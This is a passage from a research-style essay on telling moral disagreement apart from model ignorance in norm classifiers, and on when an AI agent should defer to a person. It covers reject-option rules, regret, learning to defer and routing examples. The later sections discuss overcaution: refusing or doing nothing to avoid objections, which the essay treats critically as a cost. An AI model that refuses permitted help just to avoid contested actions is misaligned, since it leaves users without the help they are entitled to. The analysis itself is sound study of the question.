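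Training on similar comments helped more reliably. On 435 comments that several systems scored, uncertainty reached 56% for the commercial model and 58% for gpt-oss-120b, a general language model. Two toxicity classifiers trained on the same collection of comments reached 75% and 77%. This fits the case for training a norm classifier on human judgments, but it is less useful as evidence about new cases because those two classifiers had probably seen the test comments.

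Yadav also found that the commercial model's confidence was the better signal for saving money, even though it didn't reflect disagreement. This was mostly a coincidence, because the model's miscalibration put an output of 0.5 near the point where removing a comment became cheaper than leaving it up.

The study also measures the accuracy and calibration of 14 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, on 56 comments, but it doesn't test whether their uncertainty follows the raters' disagreement. Lail's results suggest that stated confidence remains unreliable in at least one model of that generation. It is still an open question how well such models can forecast the vote on a moral case when asked.

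### What a moral test set would need

A test of whether a classifier can separate ignorance from disagreement has to vary the two independently. ETHICS doesn't, because all the contested cases are also unfamiliar:

| Kind of case | Model's ignorance should be | Included in ETHICS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, people agree | low | yes |
| Familiar, people are divided | low | no |
| Unfamiliar, people agree | high | no |
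| Unfamiliar, people are divided | high | yes |

A measure of total uncertainty could rank the two kinds of case in ETHICS correctly without separating moral disagreement from model ignorance. The two kinds of case missing from ETHICS would reveal this failure. Total uncertainty is high on a familiar case that divides people, even though the model has nothing to learn. On an unfamiliar case where people agree, a model that has wrongly assumed it knows the answer would have low uncertainty and a large error.

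To create unfamiliar cases, researchers could train a classifier without any posts about one topic, such as weddings or inheritance, and then test it on that topic. They could also leave in 10, 100 or 1,000 such posts and check whether estimated ignorance falls as the number rises. This is harder with a large language model, because its training data includes many stories about weddings. Retelling a story, as Russo and colleagues did, may hide its source but doesn't make its subject new. Researchers would need cases involving communities or customs that are rare in the training data.

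Each case also needs about 100 votes to show whether people are divided on it, since pairs of votes give only averages over a group of cases. With 250 cases of each kind, the test would need 100,000 votes, less than a sixth of the number in Scruples.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* extracted more than 7 million verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole and selected 135 dilemmas with known levels of controversy and certainty. These dilemmas could be reused, but the verdicts should come from new participants who can't see each other's answers. Some of those participants should judge the same dilemmas again a few weeks later.

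Lail's experiment suggests that the test should also include a simple baseline that ranks topics by how few training examples they have, and that researchers should name the main comparison before seeing any results. If counting examples works as well as estimating ignorance, a developer could skip the more complicated methods.

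## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

Separate estimates of disagreement and ignorance are useful to an agent only if it should respond to them differently. One view is that it should defer to a person when the model's uncertainty comes from ignorance and decide for itself when the uncertainty comes from a known split in opinion, since a person can supply missing knowledge but can't make a divided community agree. The opposing view is that a split is itself a reason to involve someone. The choice between these views depends largely on whose verdict the agent is trying to match. Deferring on a known split gains almost nothing if the agent is trying to match a random member of the community. But asking can be worthwhile when the verdict that matters is that of the user or someone the action would affect, even if the model predicts the vote shares exactly.

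### One penalty for every doubtful action

The Jiminy Cricket agent couldn't defer at all. It learned to play text adventures by estimating the value of each action, roughly the game reward that would follow from it. Hendrycks and colleagues then lowered the value of any action that a classifier trained on ETHICS scored as immoral:

adjusted value = value − 10, if the score is above a fixed threshold

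adjusted value = value, otherwise

A penalty of 10 was effectively a ban. Immoral conduct, weighted by severity, fell by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90 per episode, and the agent got about as far in the games as before. (The paper's text gives the drop as 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) When perfect labels from the games' source code replaced the classifier, immoral conduct fell to 0.13 per episode, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes.

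Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier outputs 0.55. The agent avoids the action just as it would avoid murder, whether 55% of people object to it or the classifier can't predict what people think. At 0.45, the agent goes ahead as though nobody objected. A penalty proportional to the score doesn't distinguish disagreement from ignorance either. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried one, the agent behaved worse and made less progress than with the threshold.

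The classifier also received each action without its context, as a sentence such as "I take the lantern." Taking a lantern is theft only if it belongs to someone else. Some of the classifier's uncertainty was therefore probably about facts that the agent might have settled by examining the room, without a person's help.

### Three rules for declining to decide

Since 1970, researchers have studied programs with a *reject option*, meaning they may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for declining. *Novelty rejection* is for cases too unlike the training data, which are the unfamiliar cases of earlier sections. *Ambiguity rejection* is for cases where the model can't recover the right answer, either because the answer varies between identical cases or because the model is too simple for the pattern. Ambiguity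 is thus broader than disagreement, since it would include both a case that evenly divides a community and a case where the model overlooks a sentence about permission.

The main rules for declining are easier to compare using one example. An assistant program that answers its user's messages has drafted a reply to a friend's dinner invitation. The user is too tired to go, but the reply says the user is ill. A norm classifier outputs 0.5 for "wrong". Suppose for now that the assistant only has to guess whether the next person would judge the reply wrong, with a loss of 1 for an incorrect guess and 0 for a correct one.

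*Chow's rule*, from 1970, is to guess the likelier verdict unless the expected loss exceeds the cost of declining. If p stands for the true vote shares, then

expected loss = 1 − max p

The rule assumes the true shares are known. In practice, developers use the model's output instead, which is 0.5 for the white lie.

The *Bayesian rule* replaces the true shares with p̄, the average of all the shares that the model considers possible:

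total uncertainty = 1 − max p̄

This is also 0.5, whatever the reason for the model's uncertainty.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, proposed a third rule, which is to decline when the expected *regret* is too high. Regret is the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true shares:

regret = average of max p − max p̄

If exactly half of people condemn the lie, the fully informed predictor would also be right half the time, so the regret is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If everyone or nobody condemns it, the informed predictor would always be right, so the regret is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

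| What the model knows about the vote | Expected loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly half of people condemn the lie | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everyone condemns it or nobody does, at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% condemn it or 80% do, at even odds | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 55% condemn it or 95% do, at even odds | 0.25 | 0 |

If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the model declines in all four rows under the Bayesian rule but only in the middle two under the regret rule. In the last row, the model's ignorance of the true share is 0.17 bits by the entropy recipe, but learning the share wouldn't help because "wrong" is the best guess either way. Regret depends on the task. Franc and Paplham show that when a model must instead report the vote shares and is scored with cross-entropy loss, its regret equals the ignorance from the entropy recipe.

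In tests on simulated data, where every quantity could be calculated exactly, the regret rule had the lowest regret, as expected of a rule designed to minimise it. With few training examples, the Bayesian and regret rules performed almost identically because ignorance made up most of the total uncertainty. Their results diverged as the training data grew. If this carries over to norm classifiers, the choice between the rules will matter more as the classifiers improve, since more of their remaining uncertainty will come from disagreement.

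A developer doesn't have to choose one extreme. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that if the aim is to limit both loss and regret while declining as rarely as possible, the best rule is to decline when

(1 − λ) · disagreement + λ · ignorance

exceeds a threshold, for some λ between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 this is the total-uncertainty rule, and at 1 it is the regret rule. With λ at 0.75, the evenly split lie scores 0.125 and the lie that everyone or nobody condemns scores 0.375. No value in the range gives disagreement more weight than ignorance, so anyone who thinks disagreement is the *stronger* reason to involve a person needs a different aim.

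Current methods are not good enough to exploit the difference between loss and regret. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen of them on images with repeated human labels. On most of the datasets, loss and regret were highest for much the same images, so it mattered little which rule a method followed. On two datasets where loss and regret clearly differed, the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates was only 4% and 9% closer to the optimal rule than the better estimate alone. Training on people's label distributions made loss and regret diverge more, which suggests that the choice of rule matters more when models are trained on such soft labels.

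### What one more opinion is worth

The argument for deferring only when the model is ignorant is that the assistant learns far more from an answer then than when people disagree. Suppose the assistant asks one random member of the community about the lie, and that person calls it wrong. If the predicted share was 0.5 and the concentration was S, the estimate rises to (0.5·S + 1) / (S + 1).

| Concentration | Estimate before | Estimate after | Wrong guesses avoided per 100 questions |
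|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.545 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 42 |

At a concentration of 100, 500 people in a row would have to call the lie wrong to bring the estimate to 0.92. One opinion lowers the chance of a wrong guess by 0.5 / (S + 1), where S is the concentration. If interrupting someone is a tenth as bad as a wrong guess, asking is worthwhile only when the concentration is below 4.

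People have limited attention, and wasted questions use it up. If an assistant meets 100 doubtful actions a week, 80 with a concentration of 100 and 20 with a concentration of 0.2, asking about all of them would prevent 8.7 wrong guesses on average. Asking only about the 20 would prevent 8.3. In Lail's labelling experiment, labels likewise removed more error when they were allocated by ignorance rather than by total uncertainty.

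Low concentration alone isn't a good enough reason to ask a person. If the model predicts 0.9 for "wrong" with a concentration of 2, and the person asked calls the act fine, the estimate falls only to 0.6. The best guess is therefore "wrong" whichever way the person answers. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) says more generally that a question has no information value if the answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it is authorised to do, nor the value of its actions. A user's "yes, send it" may teach the agent nothing about the community but still be useful because it authorises the agent to act.

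Researchers have begun to build agents that weigh such gains. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the expected benefit of each question with the effort it would require from the user, on tasks such as medical diagnosis and flight booking. Without any tuning, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark that values a question by the regret that could follow from leaving the fact unknown. It includes control facts that sound similar but don't change the best plan, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Neither study tests moral decisions, though the same calculation would apply to them.

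An agent also has to act on its uncertainty. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), language models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but they rarely ask for clarification when given one to answer. A good estimate of ignorance may therefore not change what an agent does unless a developer connects it to an explicit rule for when to ask.

### Whose verdict counts

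So far the assistant has tried to predict a random person's judgment. Few users would want that from an assistant that sends messages in their name.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a review of the field, describe a more general rule, known as *learning to defer*. The agent should hand a decision to a person when

agent's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

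High uncertainty is not enough by this rule, because the person must also be expected to do better. Whether they would depends on the verdict that counts as correct. For the white lie, the agent's expected loss is 0.5 throughout. The person's is as follows:

| Verdict that counts as correct | People are evenly split | Model is ignorant, but people agree |
|---|---|---|
| A random member of the community's | 0.5 | 0 |
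| The verdict of the person asked | 0 | 0 |

The second column assumes that the person shares the community's view. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile in every cell except the top left. Two people who agree about the model can therefore disagree about when it should defer. The agent should defer only on ignorance if the goal is to match the community, but on both ignorance and moral disagreement if the goal is to match the user.

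One good reason to let the user's verdict count here is that the friendship is the user's, and the user will have to keep up the story about being ill. That reason applies even if 95% of people have no objection to the lie. But with that much agreement, an agent that knows nothing else about the user can presume they agree and be right about 19 times in 20. When people are evenly split, the presumption is no better than chance, which gives the agent another reason to ask. Asking may also be less of a burden than it seems, because one answer about white lies can serve as a standing instruction for later invitations.

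*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025) argues that whether a person should delegate decisions to an AI system depends on the system's accuracy, its values and the options open to it. Delegating every decision is rational only if the system's values match the person's almost perfectly. The same reasoning seems to apply when an agent considers handing a decision to a person, so the person's availability isn't enough. For example, a user who wants help with a message that lies to a friend might be badly informed about local customs or care little about the friend. The user might also have an option that the assistant lacks, such as phoning the friend to explain. Handing over every contested decision would require a lot of trust in the user, much more than handing over decisions about the user's own messages.

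### Unequal stakes and outvoted minorities

Guessing the next verdict treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Yadav instead gave each option in content moderation its own penalty, and the same approach works for an agent. Suppose it is considering whether to post a group photograph from a party without asking the people in it. The penalty is 9 for posting if it wrongs someone, 1 for holding the photograph back if posting would have been fine, and 0.7 for referring the choice to a person. The table uses the share of people who condemn posting as the probability that posting is wrong.

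| Share who condemn posting | Cost of posting | Cost of holding back | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | post |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | refer |
| 20% | 1.80 | 0.80 | refer |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | hold back |

Referring the decision to a person is worthwhile when about 8% to 30% of people object. If people are evenly split, the agent should withhold the photograph. This is why Yadav finds that disagreement and the risk of a serious mistake require opposite signals. A rule that refers the most divisive cases would pick the wrong ones here.

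As Yadav states, the calculation makes the large assumption that the person's decision settles the matter, so a referral has a flat loss of 0.7. The referral transfers authority and liability but doesn't necessarily reveal a truth. If the person were just another voter, someone would still have to post the photograph or hold it back, and the expected loss would be the same as before plus 0.7 for the referral. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to defer on a known split. They make it more important to choose well, but a person improves the choice only by knowing more, having better options or having the right to decide.

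The people an action affects often have such a right, but a majority can outvote them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a study of hate speech, reports that annotators from the group a statement targets often disagree with the majority about whether it is offensive. Suppose that 100 people judge a joke, and 15 of them belong to the group it mocks. Twelve of those 15 condemn it, as do 8 of the other 85. A model that estimates the 20% condemnation rate exactly has zero regret and would guess "not wrong", which is the best prediction for a random voter, but 80% of the voters from the mocked group would disagree. Another random person would probably approve of the joke, so the agent should ask someone from the group, or at least give the group's votes more weight.

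Medicine offers a precedent for consulting people when experts are likely to disagree. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to identify patients whose diagnosis doctors were likely to disagree about, so that those patients could get a second opinion. Predicting disagreement directly from the patient's data worked better than deriving it from an ordinary classifier's output. The analogy with morals is imperfect, because a patient usually has a condition that a second doctor might identify, whereas philosophers dispute whether a lasting moral disagreement has a correct answer.

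Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, argue for sending value conflicts to people and propose a way to find them. They prompted one language model to moderate comments from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression, then compared both the verdicts and the written reasons. If the verdicts differ but the reasons are similar, the conflict may be about values. If both differ, the perspectives may rest on different readings of the comment, and more context might help. On 1,000 comments, this method ranked a highly disputed comment above a less disputed one 72% of the time, compared with 66% when using only the split in verdicts.

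That gain is modest, and it is in predicting human disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak didn't test whether sending these comments to people led to better decisions. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderators preferred to decide uncertain cases themselves, but notes that it hasn't been established whether human disagreement is a better basis than model uncertainty for choosing which cases they should see. A person may also have no answer to give. In Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiments, people often preferred flipping a coin to choosing a patient.

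### Asking for a fact, a community, a choice or nothing

"Asking a person" can mean several things, and they suit different kinds of uncertainty.

| What the agent does | With the dinner invitation | Who decides | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a fact | "Did you promise to come?" | the agent | a detail would change the likely verdict |
| Asks whose norms apply | "Is this a close friend or a client?" | the agent | communities differ from each other |
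| Hands over the choice | "Shall I say that you're ill?" | the user | the decision belongs to the user |
| Refuses to act | leaves the invitation unanswered | nobody | acting could do serious harm and no one is available |

An agent that asks a person for a fact still makes the decision itself. It should ask the question whose answer is likely to change that decision, even if it is more uncertain about something else. If people judge the lie mainly by whether the user had promised to come, asking about the promise could help a lot, even if the agent is more uncertain about what the friend is cooking.

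An agent can resolve a split that looks irreducible by asking whose norms apply. In the earlier example, 90% of one community and 10% of the other condemned an act. A model that knows only the combined share of 50% has no regret, but learning the friend's community would cut its chance of misjudging the next member's verdict from 50% to 10%. The user can probably name the community in a few words.

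Where an agent should look for an answer depends on what information is missing. Lin and colleagues cite work in which an agent questions its user when the main problem is ambiguity, but not when it is the agent's own ignorance. This doesn't contradict the regret rule, because the ambiguity in that work is about what the user wants, which the user knows best. When the agent is ignorant of a community's norms, a search or a few more votes may be a better source, because one user's impression of what people think about organ donation, for example, is weak evidence.

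Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, but refusing to act has consequences of its own. If the agent never replies to a friend's invitation, the friend cooks for someone who won't come. Unless the agent explains its refusal, the user also can't tell whether the obstacle was a missing fact or a moral disagreement.

Lin and colleagues point out that a person can help most before the agent takes an irreversible action, because that action removes options. The assistant should therefore ask before it sends the message, and offering two drafts would let the user choose quickly. An agent's stated confidence may not provide a timely warning. In experiments with up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

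### Separate routes for disputed and unfamiliar faces

In a system for recognising facial expressions, Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tried to send disputed and unfamiliar images to different places. They trained five image models separately, used the entropy formula to estimate disagreement and ignorance, and applied these steps to each image:

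1. If ignorance is above a threshold, send the image to a person for review.
2. Otherwise, if disagreement is above its own threshold, report that the expression is ambiguous.
3. Otherwise, report the likeliest emotion.

Inoshita and Ueno confusingly call the first step "reject" and the second "defer", although only the rejected images go to a person. The system's design therefore matches the view that a person should decide when the model is ignorant, but not when there is moral disagreement.

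Inoshita and Ueno tested the system on an equal mix of ordinary photographs and ones they had degraded, for example with noise or blur. With the threshold set to send 70% of the degraded images to review, the system kept 18.0% of the ambiguous ordinary faces out of review, compared with 9.8% for a rule based on a single model's confidence. They emphasise that this is about 1.8 times as many. But 82% of the ambiguous faces went to review, and sending 70% of all images to review at random would have kept 30% of them out, so the ignorance estimate evidently tended to be higher for an ambiguous ordinary face than for a degraded one.

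The overlap between the two estimates helps explain this. The disagreement estimate correlated with the annotators' disagreement at 0.66, and the ignorance estimate correlated with it at 0.59. An agent that deferred whenever this kind of ignorance estimate was high would also defer on many disputed cases, whether or not its designer intended that.

In a further test on a different collection of faces, accuracy fell from about 86% to 71%, but the ignorance estimate hardly rose. It was higher for a face from the new collection than for one from the original only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable, because the new photographs were broadly similar to the old ones. The result is worrying for norm classifiers, because stories from another community might also resemble the stories a classifier was trained on, while readers there judge them differently.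 An agent would then need a warning that this method might not give.

A single model's confidence worked better than separate estimates when the only aim was to reduce overall errors by declining images the system would get wrong. Inoshita and Ueno recommend separate estimates only where the two kinds of image call for different treatment.

### What to do with a known split

When an agent knows people are divided over an action, it can often choose a less contested one instead of deferring or picking a side. For example, "I'm afraid I can't make it tonight" gets the user out of dinner without a made-up illness. If 50% of people object to the lie and 5% to this reply, the agent avoids most of the disagreement and serves the user almost as well. A norm classifier makes such comparisons easy because it can score many drafts before anyone sees them.

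Sometimes every option is contested. In the forum post about a friend's affair, telling the wife would probably have divided people too. A strong preference for uncontested actions could also keep an agent from helping somebody who needs it, since doing nothing often attracts the fewest objections.

If people disagree along community lines, the agent can follow the local norm. This works for customs such as tipping or how bluntly to decline an invitation. It works less well when following the local norm would wrong a minority. The agent can't use the vote share to distinguish these cases.

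Otherwise, the agent can tell the user that people disagree. The assistant might send the draft to its user with a note that about half of people would object to the excuse. This takes the user less effort than deciding from scratch and leaves them free to object. The facial-expression system does something similar with an ambiguous face. But falsely reporting a split is worse than reporting nothing, because the user would think reasonable people disagree when the split only reflects the model's ignorance.

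### Mistaking one kind of uncertainty for the other

The view that an agent should defer to a person only when it is ignorant assumes that the agent answers to the community as a whole and that a person adds little besides information. The view that it should also defer when people disagree assumes that some people have a special claim to decide and that consulting them is worth the interruption. Both views assume that the agent can tell disagreement from its own ignorance, and the consequences are serious if it can't.

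An agent that misreads ignorance as disagreement can fail both to ask people and to learn from what they tell it. Suppose it is about to take a roommate's car for its user without permission, and its classifier has the blind spot from the earlier car example. The classifier outputs 0.5 with a concentration of 100, although 95% of people would condemn taking the car. The regret rule gives nearly zero, so the agent doesn't ask. If it discloses the supposed split, it wrongly tells its user that half of people would see nothing wrong. If someone happened to complain, the agent would learn little, because at this concentration one vote moves the estimate only to 0.505.

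The reverse mistake wastes questions and can also create false certainty. Suppose that people are evenly split on the white lie, but the model outputs 0.5 with a concentration of 0.2. The agent asks one person, who condemns the lie, and its estimate jumps to 0.92. If it stops there, it will treat a divisive act as one that nearly everybody condemns. Asking a second person fixes this only half the time. If they disagree with the first, the estimate returns to 0.5, but if they agree, it rises to 0.95.

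Which mistake is worse depends on what the agent is about to do. An unnecessary question about a dinner invitation takes the user a few seconds to answer. Taking the car could end a friendship of the user's, and the agent can't undo that by asking afterwards. So when an action is hard to reverse and the agent's estimates are doubtful, it has good reason to treat apparent moral disagreement as possible ignorance and ask. If the action is trivial, it can reasonably pick the less contested option without asking.
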